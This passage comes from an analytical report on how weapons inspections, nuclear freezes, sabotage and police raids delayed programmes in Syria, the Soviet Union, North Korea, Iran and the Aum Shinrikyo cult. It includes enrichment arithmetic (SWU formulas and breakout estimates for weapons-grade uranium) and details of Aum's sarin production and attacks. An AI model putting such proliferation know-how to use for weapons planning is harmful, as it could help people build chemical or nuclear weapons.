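Inspectors had therefore detected a violation in the sense that they knew the accounts did not add up, but they could not find the weapons or make anyone act. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in late 2017. The United States bombed an air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after another attack. The OPCW's members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, according to the Hindustan Times article *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Reports of attacks became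 rare after 2018, but the air strikes may explain little of that decline, because by then Assad's forces were winning the war and had less use for chemical weapons.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that the OPCW received information about more than 100 sites besides the 26 already declared. Between March 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams reached 19 locations, 15 of them undeclared. At that pace, visiting 100 undeclared sites would take more than five years, even with the government's cooperation. Land mines and missing records slow the work.

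In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "momentous discovery", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production plant, two storage facilities and hidden munitions, the foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Searchers had also found a previously undeclared chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its observation since 2014. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* places them in a category of unfilled munitions and equipment.

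The search was still producing results in early November 2026, when inspectors identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency. Later that month, Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, but the OPCW's own teams verified the most important finds.

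The inspectors probably removed most of Syria's chemical weapons programme by weight, since nothing found so far comes close to the 1,300 tonnes shipped out in 2013 and 2014. But Assad kept enough to go on killing people, and a chemical weapons ban that leaves a few working bombs in place has failed at its main purpose.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are meant for hidden sites like Syria's, but no member has ever requested one.

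Several reasons are plausible. An accuser has to reveal some of what its intelligence agencies know, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The accused can retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. The procedure also leaves time to clean up. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site, five days in all. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, but a state can clear out a small laboratory in less than five days.

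The 2013 decisions on Syria already allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites that other members named, which reduced the need for a formal challenge. That cannot explain why Britain did not make a formal challenge against Russia in 2018, after accusing it of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

An unused power to inspect might still deter violators, but only if they think someone might use it. In the deterrence condition, the chance of an inspection, q, has so far been zero, and each suspected violation that passes without a challenge gives the next violator less reason to expect one.

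### The Soviet Union: a ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded the work it forbade. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. By the late 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime.

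The lack of verification made this easier, though it was probably not the motive. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly doing the same. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but the treaty gave neither side a way to check on the other. Inspectors might have uncovered the Soviet programme and also removed one of the reasons for it.

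The programme came close to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A short visit could have settled the matter, but nobody had a right to make one, and the argument went on for over a decade. In the early 1990s a team of American and Russian scientists mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

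Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, eventually revealed the programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. The American and British governments privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw chambers for testing explosives and aerosols, and a staff member at one institute in Siberia admitted to work on smallpox. Their hosts insisted that all the work was for defence.

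The prospect of visitors had already affected the work. By Alibek's account, Gorbachev signed an order in 1990 to end Biopreparat's weapons production, and the organisation's head inserted a clause about keeping the plants ready to resume. Staff then cleaned and dismantled equipment before the foreigners arrived. Similarly, Iraqi officials in 1991 destroyed some things and hid others because they expected inspectors. A return visit to American sites in December 1991 affected Alibek himself, who saw that the old American weapons plants were derelict and soon afterwards left his job and emigrated.

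In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and banned it. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, beginning with civilian sites. Western experts visited several more civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. The process then broke down, partly because Russian officials demanded equal access to Western drug companies. The main military biological laboratories never opened to visitors. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

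The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said and made denial harder. The collapse of the Soviet economy, which left the institutes without money, probably did more than the visits to shrink the programme. The United States later paid to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant, which it could do only because Kazakhstan had become independent and agreed. Nobody outside Russia can say how much work stopped at the military sites, where no foreigner had access and the government did not change its mind.

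### Stopped, reduced or hidden

Inspectors had all three effects, and which one dominated depended mostly on their powers and on what governments would do with their findings. In Iraq before 1991, routine inspections did not stop the weapons work but pushed it to places that inspectors did not visit. After 1991, inspectors had unlimited access, backed by sanctions and the threat of war, and they helped to end the nuclear programme within about a year. In Syria they removed a large stockpile quickly, but Assad had Russia's protection and could risk keeping a reserve.

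Concealment followed inspection in every case, but it preserved some hidden programmes better than others. Iraq's hidden nuclear documents and parts were of little use without factories, whereas Syria's hidden munitions needed only nerve agent. Driving work into hiding may therefore be a success when the work needs large plants, but a failure when a few people can finish it in a small building.

The type of weapon also complicates any comparison between Iraq and the Soviet Union. Iraq had inspectors and the Soviet Union did not, but that may not fully explain the difference in outcome, because inspectors took longest to expose Iraq's biological programme. The same teams, with the same right to go anywhere, found the nuclear programme within months but needed about four years to prove the biological one, in a much smaller and weaker country. An ordinary inspectorate in the Soviet Union, with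 notice periods and restricted access, might have missed a great deal. It would probably still have made a programme of that size harder to run, because Biopreparat's large factories could not have passed as drug companies as easily under regular inspection.

Iraq accepted inspectors after losing a war, and no undefeated state has accepted comparable terms, so its experience does not establish what inspectors can achieve in a country that has not been defeated. How much Assad kept is still unknown, because inspectors have not yet visited most of the suspected sites in Syria. Inspectors might not have prevented the Soviet programme, because a government determined to build one might have refused to sign a treaty that provided for them. All three governments broke the rules, so their histories provide no evidence on whether the prospect of inspection deterred anyone else.

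## North Korea and Iran: how much time inspectors bought

Rough estimates of how long inspectors delayed weapons work are possible for North Korea and Iran, though not for Saddam's Iraq or Assad's Syria. Engineers can calculate how fast a reactor or an enrichment plant makes bomb material, so the output that a government gives up under an agreement is a measure of the delay.

### The false declaration of 1992

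North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. In its first declaration, that May, it reported that in a single trial in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. That is roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and took samples of its waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea had presented, so the two could not have come from the same batch.

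The chemical analysis proved North Korea's declaration false but could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing from it. American satellite photographs suggested that inspectors could find out at two undeclared waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused. In March it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which it suspended in June. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

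The inspectors achieved this under an ordinary safeguards agreement, before the Additional Protocol existed. But North Korea let them into the right building, probably without realising how much they could learn from dust.

### What the 1994 freeze held back

The United States and North Korea settled the crisis in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut its small reactor and its plutonium separation plant, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return it was to get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the closed plants and the stored fuel rods. They still could not visit the waste stores, because the deal postponed any accounting of past plutonium production until the power reactors were well advanced. The reactors never reached that stage.

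A CIA estimate sent to Congress in November 2002 gave production rates for the three reactors. With the usual estimate for the stored rods, the plutonium that North Korea went without was roughly as follows:

| Source | Plutonium | Significant quantities (8 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel rods unloaded in 1994 | 25–30 kg | 3 |
| Small reactor, eight years at about 6 kg a year | 48 kg | 6 |
| Two larger reactors, if completed | 275 kg a year | 34 a year |

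The last row matters most and is the least certain. North Korea's economy collapsed in the mid-1990s and famine followed, so the country might never have finished the larger reactors even without the freeze. It did not finish them after the freeze ended, and an American scientist who visited in 2004 found the 50-megawatt one badly decayed. The freeze may therefore have permanently ended work on those reactors but only delayed the rest of the programme.

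The freeze broke down over uranium enrichment. In the 1990s the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges, and in October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over a secret enrichment programme. The fuel oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. It left the NPT in January 2003, separated the plutonium from the stored fuel rods that year, and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

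North Korea took a little under four years to go from expelling the inspectors to testing a bomb. If it had worked at the same pace from mid-1994, it would have tested one in 1998, so the freeze delayed the test by about eight years. The true delay may be shorter, because North Korea could have worked on the bomb's design during the freeze, which would have reduced the time it needed after the expulsion.

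North Korea's weapons work shifted to enrichment because the freeze covered only plutonium and inspectors had no access beyond it. Centrifuges are easier to hide than a reactor, but they seem to have taken North Korea much longer to master. No outsider saw a working plant until November 2010, when North Korea showed American visitors a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The collapse of the freeze gave North Korea access to the plutonium within months and did nothing to stop the enrichment. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a later deal, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009 and has not let them back.

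In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied North Korea and three other violators and concluded that deterring a determined violator is close to impossible. They acknowledge that their sample might look skewed because every case involves a violation. North Korea's government is also isolated, and Miller argues that threats of sanctions are least likely to deter such governments. But the freeze was useful even without deterring North Korea, because it kept plutonium from a government that wanted a bomb throughout.

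### Iran's halt in 2003

Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, reports the IAEA's finding that Iran had a coordinated nuclear weapons programme between 1999 and 2003. Iran planned to build five warheads. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, one of them the enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors arrived in February 2003.

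In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published a joint judgement, made with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in the autumn of 2003. They thought Iran had stopped mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared sites. This is rare evidence that detection can lead a country to stop prohibited work. But it does not isolate the effect of inspectors, because the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq in March 2003 may also have influenced Iran.

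Other analysts doubt that the halt was complete. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* describes the 2003 decision as a plan to shrink the weapons effort and hide it better. Documents Israel revealed in 2018 suggest that Iran kept a team of experts together to continue some of the work. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a government can close a large programme and still employ the people who worked on it.

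American agencies still held in 2025 that Iran's leader had not restarted the nuclear weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). By that assessment, the halt had lasted more than 20 years. But it applied only to designing and building a warhead. Iran also paused enrichment, then resumed it in 2006, insisting it was for civilian fuel. From then on, diplomats concentrated on how quickly Iran's centrifuges could produce material for a bomb.

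### How breakout time is calculated

Breakout time is an amount of enrichment work divided by the speed of doing it. Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU), so

breakout time = SWU needed for one bomb / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Before the 2015 agreement, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, calculated how long Iran would need to make material for one bomb from natural uranium. Iran was operating about 9,000 of its first centrifuge model, each of which could do up to 1 SWU a year. He found that this would take six to seven months, which implies roughly 5,000 SWU. The 5,060 centrifuges that the agreement allowed would take about a year to do the same work.

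The amount of work depends heavily on the starting material. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, then

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. Iran Watch assumes that one bomb takes 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent and that the waste contains 0.3 per cent. It also assumes that material labelled "up to 60 per cent" is really about 54 per cent. In that case 33.4 kilograms of feed leave 13.4 kilograms of waste, and the work comes to 20 × 1.76 + 13.4 × 5.77 − 33.4 × 0.01, or about 112 SWU.

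The next table shows Iran Watch's figures for five bombs, divided by five. The figures are based on an assumed plant with 3,132 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, which could do about 14,300 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Feed for one bomb | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,485 kg | 3,893 SWU | 99 days |
| Enriched up to 5 per cent | 427 kg | 1,197 SWU | 30 days |
| Enriched up to 60 per cent | 33 kg | 112 SWU | 3 days |

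Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is removing uranium-238 from several tonnes of material. By the time the uranium reaches 60 per cent enrichment, 97 per cent of that work is done. A stockpile of 60 per cent uranium therefore shortens breakout time far more than extra centrifuges do.

### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran signed up to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States and five other powers, accepting limits on its centrifuges and uranium stockpile in return for relief from sanctions. Iran had been running more than 10,000 centrifuges and had enough low-enriched uranium for about six bombs if it enriched the material further. Under the agreement, it could use only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, for ten years. For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, too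 little for one bomb.

Inspectors had more access in Iran than in any other country at the time. They could visit the enrichment plants daily, measure enrichment levels with online monitors, and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol. If it refused access to a suspected undeclared site, a commission of the parties could order it to let inspectors in within 24 days.

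| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of November 2013 | 2–3 months |
| While Iran kept to the 2015 agreement | At least 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |

*The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) gives the estimates up to 2020. Those for 2022 and 2025 come from American officials and military intelligence, as reported by the Congressional Research Service. By these estimates, the agreement added nine or ten months to Iran's breakout time for as long as Iran observed it. The added time came from Iran having fewer centrifuges and less uranium, not from inspection itself. The inspectors' job was to confirm that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits and, if it was not, to warn other governments early enough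 for them to use the extra months.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran observed the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps from May 2019. It told the IAEA about the steps in advance, and inspectors confirmed them. Inspectors detected nearly all the breaches during this period, but the breakout time still shrank, because Iran wanted the other parties to see the breaches and restore its sanctions relief.

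Monitoring continued after Iran stopped keeping to the limits. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's old weapons programme, and Iranian officials blamed Israel. Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law to expand enrichment and end the extra inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost its access to the centrifuge workshops. It could still inspect the declared enrichment plants, so it knew how much uranium Iran had but not how many centrifuges.

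Returning to the agreement would not have fully reversed Iran's progress, since Iran would have kept the knowledge it gained from its nuclear work (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). American officials later estimated that even if Iran went back to the old limits, its breakout time would be less than a year, because it now knew how to run better centrifuges.

### What breakout time leaves out

To make a bomb from enriched uranium gas, a country must turn the gas into metal, shape the metal and build a device that compresses it. In 2015 American intelligence estimated that these steps would take Iran a year, partly in parallel with enrichment. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress in 2023 that they would take several months. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the time at about two years, although Iran could have had the enriched uranium in six months.

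The standard calculation also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants. American intelligence long thought a secret plant more likely, because inspectors would quickly notice a dash for a bomb at a declared one. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* argues that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and raced for a bomb. Iraq began such an effort in 1990, planning to take uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but war stopped it. If a secret plant is the greater danger, the months that the 2015 agreement added at declared sites matter less than the Additional Protocol and the monitoring of centrifuge workshops.

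Even for declared plants, experts reach different time estimates from the same data because they disagree about how efficient the centrifuges are and how long it takes to rearrange them, according to the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group. Few governments would want to reveal their intentions for a single untested bomb, and making several would take longer.

Breakout time also measures capacity rather than intention. If American intelligence was right that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, the longer breakout time under the 2015 agreement was useful insurance against a future decision to build a bomb, but the agreement cannot have delayed an actual bomb the way the freeze in North Korea did.

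### War and the loss of access, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and sites. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

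The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, or 13 if each bomb takes 33.4 kilograms of it, as Iran Watch assumes. The IAEA believes the material is still in Iran and that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency cannot say where any of it is now.

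In September 2025, inspectors and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to resume visits, and the UN reinstated its old sanctions resolutions. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite pictures showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It asked to visit, but Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the few inspections still taking place stopped.

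A truce followed in April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Under the memorandum, Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision. The United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

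The memorandum put the IAEA in charge of supervising the dilution but did not say when inspectors could enter, and within days the United States and Iran disagreed about access. Vice President Vance announced that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, but Iran's foreign ministry denied any plan to open the bombed sites. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the memorandum explicitly provided for IAEA supervision. An Iranian deputy foreign minister answered that access would come only with a final agreement and after practical steps to lift all sanctions.

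The deadline of 17 August passed without a deal. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, a largely symbolic step because China and Russia can veto new sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

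Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated on 29 November that inspectors could not demand access to the bombed sites while the IAEA refused to condemn the attacks. Iran also argues that the inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that the NPT contains no such condition and that openness is the best protection against attack. The legal point is strong, since the IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. The claim about protection is harder to accept, because inspectors were still working in Iran when the bombing began in June 2025.

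On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks were still possible if Washington was serious and that the June memorandum was a basis for them, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had called giving up the enriched uranium a red line. Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* reports that former officials expect accounting for the uranium to be slow even if Iran lets inspectors back in.

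### Delay from sabotage and bombing

Sabotage is the main alternative to agreements and open attack. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the equipment that controlled the Natanz centrifuges. It changed their speed until they broke, while operators saw recordings of normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and many analysts think Stuxnet was the reason.

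Estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet vary widely. Officials in the Obama administration privately put it at 18 months to two years, according to the *New York Times*. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher in London, argued in 2013 that the effect was small and may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010, which favours a low estimate. The officials who gave the higher estimate also had an interest in the operation's success. Iran did not expel inspectors over Stuxnet, and their counts of centrifuges became the best public evidence of the damage.

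Later sabotage did more to weaken the restraints on Iran. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that repairs could take nine months. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time.

Before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The strikes therefore added about six months. Two months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets. These estimates cover the whole time needed to make a bomb, so they are not strictly comparable with breakout times.

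| Measure | Estimated delay | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean freeze, 1994–2002 | About 8 years to a first test | Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon but could not search elsewhere |
| Iran agreement of 2015 | 9–10 months more breakout time while Iran kept to it | Much wider access until February 2021 |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Disputed, from almost none to 2 years | No loss of access |
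| Strikes of June 2025 | About 6 months more to build a bomb | Inspectors left and lost track of the uranium |
| War from February 2026 | None by May 2026 | Inspections stopped, then resumed only at Bushehr |

The estimate for the strikes could be too high or too low. Iran Watch calculated in 2025 that if Iran could recover its 60 per cent enriched uranium, a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges could make the material for five bombs in about two weeks once the plant was ready. Starting from natural uranium, the plant would take 16 months. It would need about as much floor space as two ice hockey rinks. Iran may have hidden centrifuges, because nobody has monitored their production since 2021. On the other hand, Israel has killed many senior scientists, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector, thinks this has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

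Bombing also affects the chance of detection, which in the simple model depends on a project's length times the detection rate. At the midpoints of the American estimates, the strikes lengthened an Iranian bomb project from about 4.5 months to 10.5. If losing the inspectors cut the detection rate by more than 57 per cent, Iran now has a better chance of finishing undetected than it had before the attack. The rate may have fallen by less, since Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the nuclear programme by 2025. But Iran now has strong reason to find the informants, and its next plant is more likely than before to be secret.

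### Two readings of the record

One reading is that inspections only postponed the problem. North Korea got the bomb after building a second route to it outside the inspectors' reach. The limits on enrichment capacity in Iran's agreement were due to start expiring in January 2026 even if every party had complied. The *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) from JINSA, an American advocacy group, argues that both the 2015 agreement and the later strikes concentrated on known enrichment sites and so brought incomplete and temporary results.

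The other reading is that inspections worked until the political agreements behind them broke down. Neither the North Korean nor the Iranian arrangement collapsed because inspectors missed something at a site they could visit. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration, and nobody has found that it separated plutonium at Yongbyon while they were monitoring the site. In Iran, they confirmed that the government was keeping to the limits and later reported how far it had exceeded them.

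The second reading fits Iran better than North Korea. The United States left the 2015 agreement while Iran was observing its limits, whereas North Korea was already buying centrifuges when the United States stopped the fuel oil. Iran might have expanded its enrichment as soon as the agreement allowed, but it would have started from a small stockpile that inspectors could see, instead of 440.9 kilograms that nobody outside Iran can find.

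## Police raids on groups making chemical and biological weapons

A cult or terrorist cell cannot expel the police, as North Korea twice expelled its inspectors, so it has to hide its weapons work or give it up. Aum Shinrikyo hid some of its work and gave up some between 1990 and 1995, and its former leaders have described what they did whenever they expected a raid.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the police, 1990–1995

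In the spring and early summer of 1990, Aum sprayed home-made bacterial cultures around Tokyo without harming anyone. It was also turning to chemical weapons, and by that summer it had built a site in the village of Namino and bought equipment to make chlorine gas there. Aum dismantled the plant because it expected a raid. The purchase of the Namino land led to the arrest of three Aum leaders that October. Police held them for about 50 days, according to Danzig and colleagues.

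The biological work resumed in 1992, 14 to 26 months after the arrests, and the chemical weapons work in June 1993, after 32 months. The police probably did not cause all of that delay. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the personal doctor of the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, told the researchers that everything the cult did depended on Asahara's moods, and another leader could not name any event that had restarted the work. In 1993 Aum fitted out a much larger chemical plant within a few months, so it could have replaced the one at Namino about as quickly. The arrests therefore delayed the work by between a few months and two and a half years. Even a few months is much longer than the 12 days or so for which raids on Kansas City crack houses reduced crime.

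In mid-1993 Aum sprayed what it thought was lethal anthrax from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police came and took samples. The cult stopped spraying, dismantled the equipment and moved the work to its rural compound near Mount Fuji, where it was producing more by August at the latest. The visit delayed the work by a few weeks. The delay might have been far longer if the police had tested the samples before 1995, but Bleek reports that they did not. In September 1993, Australian customs officers confiscated chemicals from a party of Aum members who were flying to a remote property in Western Australia. The members bought replacements in Australia and flew on, so they lost a few days at most.

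On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at three judges who were about to rule on a case against it, and killed eight people. Local police suspected a man who lived nearby. Two weeks later a leak at the Mount Fuji compound brought police to the gate, but Aum refused to let them in and they did not pursue it. Even so, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the cult seems to have destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto because it feared the police would find it. If so, Aum lost its only tested means of spreading sarin.

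In November 1994 police took soil from just outside Aum's compound and found residue from sarin production. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ), the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on its front page on 1 January 1995. Aum's leaders expected a raid and ordered their followers to destroy the chemical stocks, including about 20 litres of sarin. The disposal lasted until the end of February, and Nakagawa recalled going without sleep for the first three days. The cult also disguised its sarin plant by putting a statue of the Buddha at the entrance.

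That plant had never produced finished sarin, and Aum had already shut it in December because of dangerous faults. The newspaper report therefore deprived the cult only of its stocks and about 11 weeks of laboratory production. It did not stop the attacks. On 4 January members tried to kill the head of a victims' association with VX, another nerve agent, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice.

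Police planned to raid the cult on 22 March over a kidnapping. The soil samples gave them no grounds to prosecute, because making poison gas was not yet a crime in Japan. Asahara learned of the likely raid on 18 March and ordered an attack, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The cult made a new batch of sarin using ingredients that Nakagawa had hidden instead of destroying. On 20 March five members released it on trains converging on the station that serves Tokyo's police headquarters and main ministries, killing at least 13 people.

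The raids began two days later, as planned. By early September police had searched about 300 places and arrested 398 members. Followers who were still free attempted several more attacks, including one with cyanide at a busy Tokyo station in May, but the weapons programmes were over. The organisation survived, and the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the authorities had contained the cult but had repeatedly failed to shut it down.

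### How fear of a raid disrupts the work

The police found none of Aum's weapons before March 1995, so the cult caused most of its earlier losses itself. Danzig and colleagues found no instance in which the risk of punishment weakened the cult's commitment to chemical and biological weapons, but fear of the police repeatedly changed where, when and how it worked. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

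Secrecy was one of the things that hindered Aum's weapons work. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and leaders also did most of the research. The same people had to deal with the lawsuits and hostile neighbours that followed the land purchase, so an ordinary local dispute took time away from the weapons. Aum could not advertise for specialists as a company or government can, so it chose from followers it already trusted and put Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, in charge of growing bacteria. It also could not ask outsiders why its attacks had failed. Endo blamed the sprayers, others suspected the bacteria, and the cult never settled the question.

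Besides fear of discovery, these handicaps came from Aum's belief that it could make almost anything itself and from Asahara's impatience. When the cult tried to buy a powerful sprayer from a European company and found that it would take two months, Asahara told followers to build their own, which kept breaking. Secrecy was also limited, since about 100 members worked on the sarin plant and Aum tried without success to hire a Russian engineer to repair it.

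A longer project leaves more time for detection, and for a lawsuit, a leak or a newspaper story to frighten the group into stopping. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues suggest that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. Pressure should therefore disrupt biological work more than chemical work. Aum's experience cannot confirm this, because its biological weapons would probably have failed anyway.

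Aum's destruction of its stocks in January 1995 may have saved the most lives. For the subway attack, Aum prepared 6 or 7 litres of liquid that was only 35 per cent sarin, half the concentration it had used in Matsumoto. If the 20 litres it had destroyed were as pure as the Matsumoto batch, they held about six times as much sarin as the subway mixture. Danzig and colleagues believe that the attack would have been much deadlier if Aum had kept its purer stock.

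Haste also weakened the Tokyo attack. Aum had two days to prepare and no spraying truck, so its members carried the sarin onto the trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with umbrellas. They failed to open three of the 11 bags.

### What the interviews can support

Danzig and colleagues list 25 interviews with former members between 2008 and 2012. Twenty were with two men, Nakagawa and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya, both of whom Japanese courts had sentenced to death. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, and the rules forbade recording. Nakagawa also commented on drafts of the study. Endo refused to talk, so the account of the biological programme comes largely from people who did not run it.

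Even so, the prisoners often admitted their own guilt, and their accounts of who gave the orders matched other reports. The public record confirms several of the dates, including the dates of the arrests, the newspaper report and the subway attack. The evidence on motive is weaker. The study's claim that the cult dismantled its plant because it feared a raid depends on memories at least 15 years old, although an innocent reason for doing so just after the arrests is hard to imagine. The researchers certainly relied on some faulty memories. In the second edition, they withdrew their earlier finding that the plant had produced a small amount of sarin.

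Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same project, argues instead that the lack of consequences for Aum's early crimes emboldened the cult, and that a firm response to small offences may prevent larger ones. In November 1989 members murdered a lawyer who opposed the cult, his wife and their baby son. They left an Aum badge in the family's home, but police did not visit the cult until 16 days later, when Asahara was in Germany. Japanese experts told the Senate investigators that official inaction over the years had given Aum a "delusion of invincibility".

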